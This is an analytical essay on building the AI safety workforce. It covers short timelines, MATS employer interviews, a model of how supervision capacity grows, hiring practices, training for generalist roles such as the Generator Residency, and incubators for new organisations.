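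Bergal accepts that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as school pupils, but she thinks most other field-building remains worthwhile even if timelines are very short. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* adds that some school pupils also do useful work within a year. Both are describing cases they have noticed, which are likely to be the successes. Programme organisers need to know how long the typical participant takes to start doing useful work, counting those who never do.

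The argument for the opposite conclusion starts from the time that mentoring takes. A researcher who spends one day a week on a fellow for ten weeks gives up two working weeks. That is well worth it if the fellow then contributes for a year, and still worthwhile if they contribute for two months. If the fellow never becomes useful, the field has lost two weeks of an experienced person's work when it had only 18 months left. Short timelines make both the gain and the loss matter more, so the decision depends on how many trainees will become useful in time.

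### Whether newcomers can keep up with AI

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. The commenter thinks that perhaps half of those who take up AI safety in earnest over the coming year will fall short of "intelligence escape velocity", meaning that they would never catch up with the best AI systems at research because the systems would improve faster. The commenter would therefore start to give less priority to the earliest stages of training.

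Recent evidence makes this more plausible. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best experts only about four months earlier.

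Neither beginners nor experts can hope to overtake a model at choosing experiments when it has already passed the experts and is still improving this quickly. If falling behind AI were reason enough to turn beginners away, it would also be reason to dismiss many senior researchers. A person is still worth training if they add something to what the models can do, such as choosing which problem to work on, noticing that a result is misleading, or deciding whether to trust a model's account of what it did. *TasteVal* set the tasks in advance, so it provides little evidence about the choice of problem.

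Companies that use AI heavily still need people for now, though the people who steer Google DeepMind's models are mostly not beginners. DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of its code changes required a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. But by the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who helps to lead the lab, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

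Another commenter replied to the pessimistic forecast that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. In this commenter's view, most of it comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and some comes from building tools that might, for example, help countries or companies coordinate. The commenter added that models help newcomers too, and that the very capable people drawn in by field-building will have been using AI to improve their skills and don't need five years of research experience to be useful.

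Someone defending the forecast conceded that it applies much less to policy and communications, and that five years of experience is unnecessary. But they argued that a researcher's job is becoming one of managing a group of AI agents, and that an agent will soon be able to do that job too if the person in it lacks some minimum knowledge of AI safety. Another objection in the thread was that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to advance, even if their eventual impact lies elsewhere, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them.

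The reply about policy and communications seems the stronger of the two. Models can draft a briefing or an article, but a legislator may want to question a person who will still be answerable for the advice next month. The reply about models helping newcomers is less reassuring, because the same models also help employers to manage without them. An experienced researcher who can direct ten agents may have less use for a junior colleague, however much AI has improved that colleague's work. (MATS has asked employers how many juniors they expect to want.)

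This can change the reserve's value a lot. Suppose the 40% chance of a surge falls within the next two years and urgency doubles the value of a month's work to $40,000. Upkeep costs only $4,000, and with a fifth of the reserve lost each year, 72% of it is usable on average. The expected benefit is about $69,000 against costs of $34,000, so short timelines alone make the reserve look much better than it did over five years. If AI overtakes half of the trainees before the surge comes, the benefit falls to about $34,600, and the reserve barely pays for itself.

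A reserve of policy specialists would largely avoid that loss but would be harder to maintain, because few employers outside the field would keep them in practice. More of them would leave or let their knowledge go out of date unless somebody paid them to continue.

Cutting the earliest stages, as the pessimistic commenter suggests, would save little money. If AI overtook half of the people BlueDot's 2022 course added to the field, the cost per useful person would double to about £15,000, still far less than the estimates for MATS. The stronger reason to cut early stages is the time they take. A beginner who takes an introductory course in spring 2027, a bootcamp in the summer and a fellowship in the autumn would be looking for a first job at the end of the year, perhaps six months before the automated coder that Kokotajlo forecasts. A security engineer who took the same introductory course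 could start applying it by the summer.

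## MATS's employer interviews and the proposals to fund supervision and hiring

AI safety employers expect to want fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Many now hire few juniors, but because they have too few experienced people to supervise them. These findings come from MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so Teichman had less evidence about governance.

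Interviewees told him that even an organisation with money can't expand quickly, because each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse. The field's supervision capacity is the number of juniors its experienced staff can manage well at one time. An employer that has used up its share of this capacity looks for people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

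Such an employer also can't risk a bad hire, so it trusts its own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague it knows well, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A newcomer has neither. Fellowships matter so much for getting a job partly because they give someone with a reputation several months to watch the newcomer work.

A few of the larger, well-established organisations had people who could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. The leading AI companies separate safety research from implementation, the work of building safety measures into products without making the models worse at other things. They fill implementation jobs mainly with their own engineers, so more supervisors would not open these jobs to fellows.

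Interviewees based their forecast about juniors on what they had seen of AI agents, which now write entire features at some companies. Senior engineers get much more out of the agents because they notice and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept whatever the agent produces, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Most technical employers still want what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. But a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

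### How much the interviews can establish

Employers can describe what they look for, but they rarely find out whether the people they rejected would have done well. An employer who says senior people are scarce may also mean that they are scarce at the salary on offer, or among people the employer has heard of. Teichman calls his work a synthesis of impressions and gives almost no counts, so readers can't tell whether the lack of supervisors came up in eight interviews or 20.

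MATS also has an interest in the answers, because it trains juniors and the write-up ends by inviting donations. It benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. The forecast that employers will want fewer juniors goes against its interest, which makes the forecast more believable as an account of what people told Teichman, though not necessarily as a prediction.

A reader asked how well the previous edition, from 2024, had held up. Teichman hadn't formally checked, but thought its predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change". In 2024, small organisations had little use for more Connectors, because most had been built around one founder's ideas and needed people to carry them out. If demand can reverse like this in two years, redesigning training around a forecast for 2030 would be rash.

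*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agrees that supervisors are in short supply, but it relies partly on Teichman and notes that much of its evidence comes from Kidd and MATS. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) is more independent. It covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only about four of these jobs (6%) were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had senior titles. This fits Teichman's account, but it would also fit if employers had replaced junior staff with AI.

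### A model of supervision capacity

Suppose that each senior person supervises three juniors, and that a quarter of the juniors become supervisors after two years. A field with 100 supervisors then has 300 supervised juniors. Two years later 75 of them have become supervisors, which makes 175 in all, and capacity has grown by about 32% a year. In general,

*annual growth = (1 + n × q)^(1/T) − 1*

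Here n is the number of juniors per supervisor, q is the share of juniors who become supervisors, and T is the number of years this takes. The model does not include departures. If a tenth of the existing supervisors left each year, growth would fall to about 25%.

Admitting more juniors than the field can supervise doesn't make supervision capacity grow faster. If 600 people finish their training, 300 still find a supervised post and 75 of those still become supervisors. Employers might choose slightly better people from the larger group, which would raise q a little. Supervisors could instead take six juniors each, but capacity would grow more slowly than with three each if fewer than one in eight of those juniors went on to supervise.

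| Change to the example | Annual growth | Supervisors after four years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 306 |
| Twice as many trainees, same supervision | 32% | 306 |
| Each supervisor manages four juniors | 41% | 400 |
| A third of juniors become supervisors | 41% | 400 |
| Juniors become supervisors after 18 months | 45% | 445 |
| 20 supervisors join from other fields at the start | 32% | 368 |
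| Each supervisor manages only two juniors | 22% | 225 |

The inputs are invented, so the differences between the rows matter more than the totals. The gains from helping each supervisor manage more juniors well, or from helping juniors learn to supervise, compound from one generation to the next. A single round of senior recruitment makes the field permanently 20% larger than it would have been but doesn't change its growth rate.

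### What the same money could buy

Research managers are one way to raise n. They take over the parts of supervision that don't require a senior scientist, such as planning a project, checking on progress and noticing when someone is stuck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher, but that these posts are particularly hard to fill. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building come from targeting "amplifiers", MATS's term for a group that includes managers of researchers and projects.

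Kairos is hiring research managers to support SPAR's newer and less experienced mentors. The advertised salary is $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Suppose a research manager costs $150,000 a year with overheads and lets five senior people supervise four juniors each instead of three. That adds five supervised places at $30,000 each per year, about what MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing for ten weeks. When trained people are already waiting for supervised posts, a funder would do better to pay for the year of supervision.

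However, the $150,000 pays only for supervision. If the five juniors earn $100,000 each, their salaries require another $500,000 a year, and without that money the research manager has nobody extra to manage. The employer's size also matters. In MATS's 2024 interviews, organisations with fewer than ten staff often had little need for amplifiers, while those approaching 20 needed them badly. According to McAleese, the average technical organisation has about nine staff, so several of them might have to share a research manager.

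Recruiting senior people from outside the field works faster, since they can supervise as soon as they know enough about AI safety. Hiring a supervisor away from another safety organisation doesn't increase the number of supervisors in the field. Many experienced people seem interested. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for professionals moving into AI safety, drew more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob's *Lateral workshop applications a case study* reports that the organisers expanded the workshop and still had no room for some of the top candidates.

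It is less clear whether such people can supervise researchers. In another set of interviews with AI safety organisations, one participant thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle. Another thought a newcomer could learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. An employer could test this fairly cheaply by putting an experienced outsider in charge of two or three projects and asking the researchers after three months whether it had helped.

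Funders could also pay mentors for their time. The two working weeks that a mentor spends on each fellow are worth about $12,000 for someone earning $300,000 a year. But paying a busy researcher doesn't give them more hours, and their employer still loses two weeks of their work. The money would help more if it went to an academic who could use it to teach less, or to an independent researcher who would otherwise take contract work.

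### Why so many people volunteer to mentor

MATS turns away people who volunteer to mentor, which is odd if supervision is so scarce. Kidd reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications grow by about 50% a year, twice as fast as the field. According to the page for MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort, 57 of 115 prospective mentors took part. MATS has since become more selective.

Counting mentors exaggerates capacity, though, because each one now takes fewer fellows. MATS's summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, or more than four fellows per mentor. The ratio fell to 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026, when 100 mentors took 120 fellows. At the 2022 ratio, they would have taken about 440. Some mentors now work in research groups that may share fellows, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable.

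Mentoring a three-month project is also much easier than managing an employee. The mentor chooses a question and meets the fellow regularly until a set end date, while MATS pays the stipend and arranges the housing. If the project fails, the mentor has lost some hours. A manager has to find useful work for someone for years, judge how well they do it, help them improve, and perhaps dismiss them, and the employer has to pay them throughout. Someone who gladly mentors a fellow every summer may therefore work for an organisation that can't take on a junior employee.

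The growth in mentor applications is therefore compatible with the shortage that Teichman's interviewees described. But it weakens the argument that fellowships should cut intake because nobody is left to run the projects. Some applicants MATS declines may be poor mentors, but a research manager could make an inexperienced mentor adequate, as Kairos hopes to do at SPAR. Mentoring is also good practice for management, so a fellowship may produce future supervisors from its mentors as well as its fellows.

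### What a cut in intake would do to future supervisors

In the model, the new supervisors of 2028 come from the juniors of 2026. If training shrank so much that employers could find only 150 juniors for the first two years instead of 300, the field would have about 138 supervisors after two years instead of 175. Even if recruitment then recovered completely, it would have about 241 after four years instead of 306. Money could not close the gap quickly, because new juniors would still need two years to learn the job.

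A smaller cut might not do this damage. If 600 trainees compete for 300 supervised posts, cutting the number of trainees to 400 still leaves enough to fill every post. The field probably trains more research fellows than it has junior posts, so it could lose some fellowship places before employers ran short of juniors. But even a small cut could lose potential supervisors, who may be rare and hard to identify from an application form. Employers often discover them only by watching them work, and a smaller intake gives employers fewer people to watch.

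Employers could cause the same shortage by hiring fewer juniors. If AI leads each senior person to keep one junior instead of three, capacity grows by only 12% a year. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains for two years may leave for another employer as soon as they become useful. Funders therefore have a reason to share the cost of junior jobs, even if they don't fund more fellowships.

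If timelines are short, experienced people from other fields become a better investment than juniors who would later supervise. A junior who starts work this month would become a supervisor in December 2028, after Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an automated coder.

### Slow hiring and experienced candidates

Employers could also make better use of the people already applying. In the 25 interviews with career changers and hiring staff that produced the figure of 670 applicants for one post, estimates of how long employers spend on each application ranged from 30 seconds to five minutes. At five minutes each, one person could read all 670 in 56 hours, or seven working days. Reading applications therefore can't explain a hiring process that took one candidate eight months and eight stages.

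That candidate was applying to manage a small team. If the team would have included three juniors, the field lost 24 months of supervised junior work during the eight months the post was empty. Filling the post in three months would have saved 15 of those 24 months. Faster hiring may let the organisation fill junior posts that depend on having a manager, although it doesn't create the manager's post.

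Five of the seven people on the hiring side said questions meant to test candidates' values really tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes they had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Some candidates had interviewers who were still learning to judge the relevant kind of work, and a few interviews relied heavily on AI-generated questions.

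Most of the career changers volunteered after reading an earlier article about the same problem, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found a job in the field from those still looking. These weaknesses matter less for what the hiring staff admitted about their own questions.

A reader who had worked in regulated finance commented that firms there accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a post empty. AI safety organisations have some reason to be more careful, since a bad hire does more damage in a team of nine than in a bank. But leaving a post empty out of caution also does harm, and more so when the post is a supervisor's.

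### Trials, longer observation and references

Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week work trials used only to find out who could work well in their organisation. They thought these would let them assess four or five times as many people as three-month fellowships do, though most of the research would be lost. The shorter length alone would account for only about three times as many. The organisation where candidates with impressive CVs did poorly in work trials provides some support for the idea, because someone with a less obvious background did very well in them.

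Trials take up the time of senior researchers, who are already scarce. If a senior researcher spends two days observing each of five candidates, one hire takes ten days of supervision. Trials also suit people who are between jobs. Someone with a job and children can't easily take four weeks off, and interviewees reported that travel and visas made even a test of a few days difficult.

Employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. This seems to conflict with the wish for four-week trials, but an employer could use a short trial to rule out people who clearly don't fit and then observe the rest for longer. MATS already makes longer observation possible, as fellows in its *Autumn 2026* programme can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months. At the main programme's rate of $5,000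 a month, the stipend alone would cost $30,000 to $60,000 for each fellow.

Of the hiring proposals, an extension comes closest to creating a job, because it pays someone to do supervised work, though only temporarily. It also occupies a mentor who might otherwise take a new fellow. MATS selects fellows for extensions after seeing their work, so comparing their later careers with those of other fellows wouldn't show how much the extension helped.

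Employers also asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed, communication and independence. They get little from academic references because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS's mentors already give each fellow four marks, but a fellow who gets a high mark on one usually gets high marks on the others. An employer who saw the marks would therefore learn roughly how good the mentor thought the fellow was, but not much about the fellow's particular strengths.

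A referee's affiliation may also count for more than it should. In the unsigned analysis of MATS application records, references from AI safety organisations were the type most closely linked to selection. They were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, and most of that link disappeared after controlling for other information. A mentor's evaluation would be more useful if it described what the fellow did without help and ranked them against everyone the mentor had supervised before. But mentors who take one or two fellows a year would need several years to build up a comparison, and any mentor may be tempted to exaggerate once the evaluation affects who gets a job.

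Better trials and references match people to posts that already exist, so they may decide only whether Maya or Tom gets the job.

### Shared lists and joint recruitment

When organisations share promising candidates, they often do it by hand. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), the director of a fieldbuilding organisation that runs the communications programme Frame describes asking a contact at an organisation such as BlueDot for its list, searching a spreadsheet, and copying the likely names into another system. Those people must then fill in a new application that repeats some questions they have already answered.

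Kairos is piloting a shared database called Talent Commons with several American field-building organisations. It includes people only with their consent, and they can see their entries or withdraw. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests that programmes could also refer applicants who narrowly missed a place directly to one another, but doubts that programmes would trust each other's judgement or find the time. Horizon, which prepares people for AI policy jobs, does more than most for its best rejected applicants. It invites them to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, gives them $400 of credit towards application reviews, and puts them on talent lists.

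The headhunting service at 80,000 Hours has tried a large shared list. De Santis (2026), in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, reports that the service has more than 16,000 candidates and has helped to place over 40 people since 2025. In its latest quarter, it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. If it had averaged half that many over six quarters, it would have run about 560 searches, or 14 for each placement, though some of the recent ones may still lead to a hire.

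About half the people eventually hired for the posts the service searched for had never been in its database. A list of people who narrowly missed a fellowship would be far smaller and might miss even more of the eventual hires. Some of the 40 may also have found similar work without the service, and De Santis doesn't estimate how many. The results suggest that shared lists are useful to employers but won't lead to jobs for many of the people looking for work.

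A database that included every rejection could do harm. If a good candidate applies to six programmes that each have a 30% chance of recognising their ability, and the programmes judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will recognise it. If all six rely on the first one's verdict, the chance falls to 30%. Sharing only favourable assessments would avoid much of this problem.

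*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* takes that approach by proposing letters of recommendation. The letters would save time only if the second fellowship trusted them enough to skip a stage. Otherwise, reading them would add work.

Joint recruitment would save more time, though it would not create more jobs. Suppose five organisations are each hiring one person for similar operations roles, and 500 people each apply to three of them. At two hours per application, the candidates spend 3,000 hours. A shared first stage would reduce that to 1,000 hours. If employers spend five minutes on each application, it would also reduce their total time from 125 hours to 42.

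Employers could test a shared form before relying on it. One suggestion is to run it alongside the usual applications for one round and pay people for the extra work. The organisers could then look for a score below which employers would have rejected almost everyone anyway.

One of the career changers recommended a more ambitious model, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment. Those who passed could join any federal agency that wanted them, and had two paid years to find out whether they suited the work. The scheme served one very large employer, whereas AI safety organisations are small and disagree about what they want. To copy the scheme's job placements, each organisation would have to set aside a salary and a supervisor before the assessment began.

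## The Generator Residency, incubators, and training for work other than research

If employers want fewer junior researchers, fellowships could prepare people for other jobs. Kairos and Constellation announced a programme to do this in April 2026, in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. They had talked to about 30 leaders of AI safety organisations over six months, and senior people kept telling them that the hardest posts to fill were outside research. Employers wanted generalists who could run programmes, recruit staff, support a director or start an organisation. About 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while seven programmes of other kinds would produce around 300.

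Kairos and Constellation also think that each additional researcher does less good than before, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. In their view, the field has more good ideas ready to use than it has the political will and people to carry out.

Their programme, the Generator Residency, offered 15 to 30 places at Constellation's offices in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August. Residents got $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. They would spend the first few weeks writing and revising project pitches, then carry out one project, alone or in a group, with its own budget and advice from people at organisations such as METR and Redwood. A resident might run a conference, design a fund to pay for independent researchers' computing, or build a recruitment system for two or three small employers. Some could stay for another three months.

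The organisers hoped to find full-time roles within 12 months for a majority of the residents who wanted jobs. They estimate that existing routes lead to only five to ten hires of field-building generalists a year. The first cohort had 27 residents, so if all of them wanted jobs, meeting the goal would mean placing at least 14, more than those routes supply in a year.

### What the first cohort did

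*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes most of the residents' projects. Two residents organised the Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals. Two others set up an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical people considering policy work. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, the shared database that Kairos is piloting. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of his time there on recruitment. A few projects, such as a platform for interviewing AI models about their welfare, were closer to research.

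About two-thirds of the residents worked mainly on recruiting, training or placing other people. A commenter on *On revolutionary love in AI safety* had heard people compare the field to a pyramid selling scheme, in which the easiest way to get paid is to sell the dream to somebody else. The commenter didn't think anyone was being malicious, but worried that as training programmes grow, so does the "air gap" between the people who run them and the researchers at the cutting edge.

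This is a fair worry about a programme whose graduates often go on to run programmes, since trainers can keep training more trainers without anyone doing research. But some of the residents' work should reach researchers fairly directly. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers about the challenges they face, and says new managers at AI safety organisations typically get no training. He is piloting workshops based on those interviews. If the workshops let each manager supervise one more junior well, the field's supervision capacity would grow faster every year. Andrew Wei worked on recruitment and strategy at METR, which needs people for its own research.

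In a job advertisement for someone to run the next cohort, Kairos calls the first one successful. It hasn't published job placements, and the 12 months it allowed for participants to find jobs don't end until August 2027. The residency has so far attracted people who start projects quickly, which is encouraging, but the organisers selected them for this.

### How scarce generalists are

The figure of 300 fellows overstates how many people are training for generalist jobs. It includes journalists, entrepreneurs, people heading for government, and fellows of the Frame Fellowship, which is for people who make content about AI safety and took 11 of more than 150 applicants for its first cohort, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Kairos's own Pathfinder, another of the seven programmes, now supports over 100 student organisers of university groups each semester.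 It may therefore account for a third or more of the 300, and the vast majority of these organisers still intend to become researchers. None of the seven programmes mainly teaches operations.

But a small number of trainees doesn't prove a shortage, because there are also fewer non-research jobs. Kairos and Constellation say that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. If the numbers are 300 and 3,000, the field trains one new generalist for each existing one and about 0.75 new researchers for each existing one, so generalists would be getting slightly more training relative to their numbers. If there are only 600 technical staff, as McAleese counts, the field trains almost four new research fellows for each of them, and researchers would be getting more.

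Evidence from hiring is more useful. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. Those requirements are strong commitment to the mission, general competence, and more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. Kairos and Constellation don't name the employers or give figures for individual vacancies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports the same pattern, also based on anecdotes.

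A job can attract hundreds of applicants and still have only a handful who are qualified. Suppose that 400 people apply and that one in five meets each of the three requirements. If the requirements are unrelated, only about three people meet all of them. If the employer taught the necessary AI safety knowledge after hiring, 16 people would qualify. So part of the shortage comes from what employers require before hiring.

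How much they could relax depends on the job. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance and law, for which an employer can hire a professional who knows little about AI safety, from "soft ops", such as running a fellowship. Someone who runs a fellowship has to decide which mentors and projects are worth supporting, and a newcomer may not notice that a fashionable project is useless. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a former organiser of EA groups writes that they needed six months on a paid fellowship to become a field-builder and can't imagine having managed without something similar.

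Some people doubt the shortage. Marius Hobbhahn wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he started Apollo Research, that he no longer worried about finding operations staff, because many good ones wanted to enter the field. A commenter on Marais's post about trying to become a generalist in AI safety called it insane to expect seasoned professionals to write publicly to get noticed. The commenter thought such demands showed that there were too many candidates and too little money, and asked why everyone was "dancing around this fact". An employer who wanted to hire generalists agreed that writing was usually poor evidence, and preferred candidates who had clearly succeeded at the work itself.

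It's hard for a junior to show that, because organisations won't give an important operational post to someone untested, and juniors have few places to get tested. A poor research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, but a junior who forgets a visa deadline or mishandles the payroll can hurt the whole organisation. One organiser who commented on the Generator announcement found many good staff by "watching which volunteers got things done and stealing them", and now runs volunteer days on projects outside the organisation's core work. This lets the employer test people at little expense, but Marais spent six months on unpaid work of this kind, whereas the residency pays people while they prove themselves.

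If the shortage is real, training a generalist does more good than training another junior researcher of similar ability. The generalist fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty for lack of qualified applicants, and so doesn't displace another candidate.

The shortage is small in absolute terms, though. If the field has 300 to 500 generalist posts and grows by 25% a year, it adds 75 to 125 such posts each year. Moving one research fellow in 20 into generalist training would supply at least 100 people, enough to fill most of the new posts, but the other 95% of fellows would still be looking for research jobs.

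The supply of people for work other than research is already growing. Since April, MATS has launched a track for founders and field-builders, SPAR is setting up a category for generalist projects, and Kairos says many more people are moving out of research. Demand for these people is growing too, partly because field-building organizations are hiring. Kairos has grown from three staff in January to 12 now, and it advertised ten more posts when it announced its $50 million grant. A funder that cut back on training would therefore also reduce the demand for people to run it.

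Kairos and Constellation add that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. That would favour generalists, but Kairos also says the surge in applications forced it to get better at automating large parts of its own operations and screening. Junior staff who mostly process applications may therefore not be much safer from automation than those who mostly run experiments.

### Redirecting people who train as researchers

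Chris Clay had made a similar case in 2025. He counted over 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. He argued that someone who is better than 94% of people at research, and so just misses a fellowship, might be better than 99% at advocacy or government work. Many of the people who run AI safety organisations got into the field through their research, so they may be better at research than at their current jobs.

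Clay also thought that employers would favour a former MATS fellow over an outsider with years of management experience. A reader who had done a lot of hiring said he would choose the fellow. He said he could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, and had done so, but he couldn't teach a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. This is a good reason to promote researchers to lead research teams, but it doesn't apply to hiring somebody to organise conferences or keep the accounts.

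If the claim about the top 10% refers to applicants, selectors can't reliably identify that group. With a correlation of 0.5 between application scores and later performance, the top-scoring tenth of applicants would include only about a third of the best-performing tenth. Programmes may respond to the claim by admitting fewer researchers and more generalists, but if they admitted only the researchers with the highest scores, they would turn away most of those whom Kairos and Constellation still want.

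It makes more sense to redirect people once a fellowship has shown what they are good at. This rarely happens now. Kairos and Constellation say that research fellowships are much better at turning people who are open to different kinds of work into researchers than at making researchers consider other work. A mentor who has watched someone for ten weeks could tell them that their experiments were ordinary but that the group depended on their organising, and introduce them to two employers. This would take little time or money, though a fellow who came to do research may not want to hear it.

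### Recruiting people in mid-career

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers who want experience and commitment to AI safety usually have to choose between committed juniors and seniors who don't care much about the mission. One solution is to persuade experienced people to care. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach them a reasonable amount about AI safety. It also argues that a three-month fellowship is a poor entry route for someone who would have to leave a good job and take a large pay cut with no promise of work afterwards.

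Under the proposal, organisers would first invite people with a strong record to a short workshop, then give transition grants to those who decided to move, and finally match them with a co-founder, advisers or an employer. The model is Praxis, an event that two people from the Generator Residency organised in August. They used competition results to find 40 of the best debaters of the past two decades, invited them to a weekend of talks, and are now helping those who are interested with applications.

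Headhunting avoids much of the waste of open applications, since nobody spends two hours on a form for Praxis only to be rejected. But operations has no equivalent of debating's years of public results, so an organiser couldn't search for an excellent head of finance in the same way. For many of the jobs that AI safety needs to fill, someone would still have to advertise or ask around.

A sceptical commenter thought the obstacles facing mid-career people might be useful because they select for commitment, but conceded that family obligations can stop even committed people. The commenter also worried that if the field recruited heavily from debating, brilliant debaters might persuade it to pursue the wrong strategy. I expect that risk to be smaller for operations managers, who have fewer chances to set strategy.

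Employers may also be looking in too few places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that EA organisers are almost the only pool of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. A reader found this astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has chapters in every state, and labour, religious and health movements also employ many organisers. The author replied that such people exist but don't form a group that an employer can easily approach. Inviting 40 of them to a weekend event would be a cheap way to find out how many would move into AI safety.

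### How founding creates jobs

A founder who raises money can offer jobs to several trainees. In 2023, Hobbhahn thought he could have staffed a handful of new organisations from Apollo's applicants alone. He guessed that between two and 20 times as many capable people wanted to work in AI safety as there were places for them. The lower figure is for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one is for those who would need up to six months and decent mentorship. He had no solid method, and the higher figure depends on mentorship that was already scarce.

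Hobbhahn answered that mentors don't appear on their own. Many capable ones work at large AI companies, where they have good pay and good colleagues but teach few newcomers. Some fairly junior people would also become good mentors if they got the chance. Whether a new organisation adds supervision therefore depends on what its founder was doing before. Suppose Maya leaves her team, which tests AI models, after five years to start her own organisation and hires juniors like Tom.

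| What Maya did before | What happens at her old employer | Change in supervised junior jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised three juniors | A colleague takes over her team | +3 |
| Supervised three juniors | Nobody can take over, and the three jobs end | 0 |
| Did research at a company that would not let her hire | Nothing changes | +3 |
| Finished a fellowship last summer | She had no employer | +1, if she can manage one person well |

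Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000 to support five people for six months. That is about $1,900 to $3,800 per person per week, similar to the $3,000 a week that MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. A funder could therefore pay for a temporary job for roughly the price of a fellowship place, but the group would have no mentor unless one of the five could fill that role.

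He also argued that little would be lost if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing and could later apply elsewhere with more experience. This argument is convincing when applied to people who have no other way into the field, but less so for an experienced founder, whose old team goes without a supervisor in the meantime.

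*AI safety undervalues founders* makes the argument for the whole field. Kidd wants AI safety to become ten to 100 times larger in eight years, and thinks founders and training programmes are the main constraints. Growth of 25% a year would make the field six times larger over that period. Becoming ten times larger would require 33% a year, which is below the 40% implied by McAleese's totals, but becoming 100 times larger would require 78%. Founders are therefore much more important to the higher target than to the lower one.

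New organisations can't absorb the surplus of research fellows quickly. Creating 1,000 jobs would take about 110 new organisations with nine staff each, and Kidd counts only about 150 organisations that promote AI safety today. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes a guess that people start somewhere in the low tens of organisations each year, and that perhaps only a few of those have much impact.

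### What incubators offer

An incubator helps people start organisations, usually with money, advice and introductions. *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, a funding proposal from Catalyze, describes a plan to bring up to 20 people to London in the first half of 2024 and pair researchers with entrepreneurs. According to Catalyze's *AI safety incubation program applications open*, the programme lets participants test how well they work with a possible co-founder before committing, and introduces them to mentors and donors. The pilot eventually ran in the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze reports that eleven organisations took part and that some had received initial funding.

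Seldon Labs runs a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco for companies that work on AI security and on checking AI systems. It invests in them and helps them find customers. Its second batch, from January to April 2026, had room for five to ten teams. The companies in its first batch together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic.

When a reader asked how much of this would have happened anyway, Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran claimed responsibility for at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of the $10 million. He also said that Workshop Labs, one of the companies, credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, and that Seldon had blocked an investor who might have ruined another company's mission. Kran deserves some credit for answering the question, since few programmes do, but he is assessing his own work.

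Halcyon Futures, a non-profit that also invests in companies, looks for "accomplished leaders" rather than beginners. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in a profile on Founder Lodge that Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years, and that they went on to raise over $300 million. That averages up to $15 million each, though a few large companies could account for most of the total.

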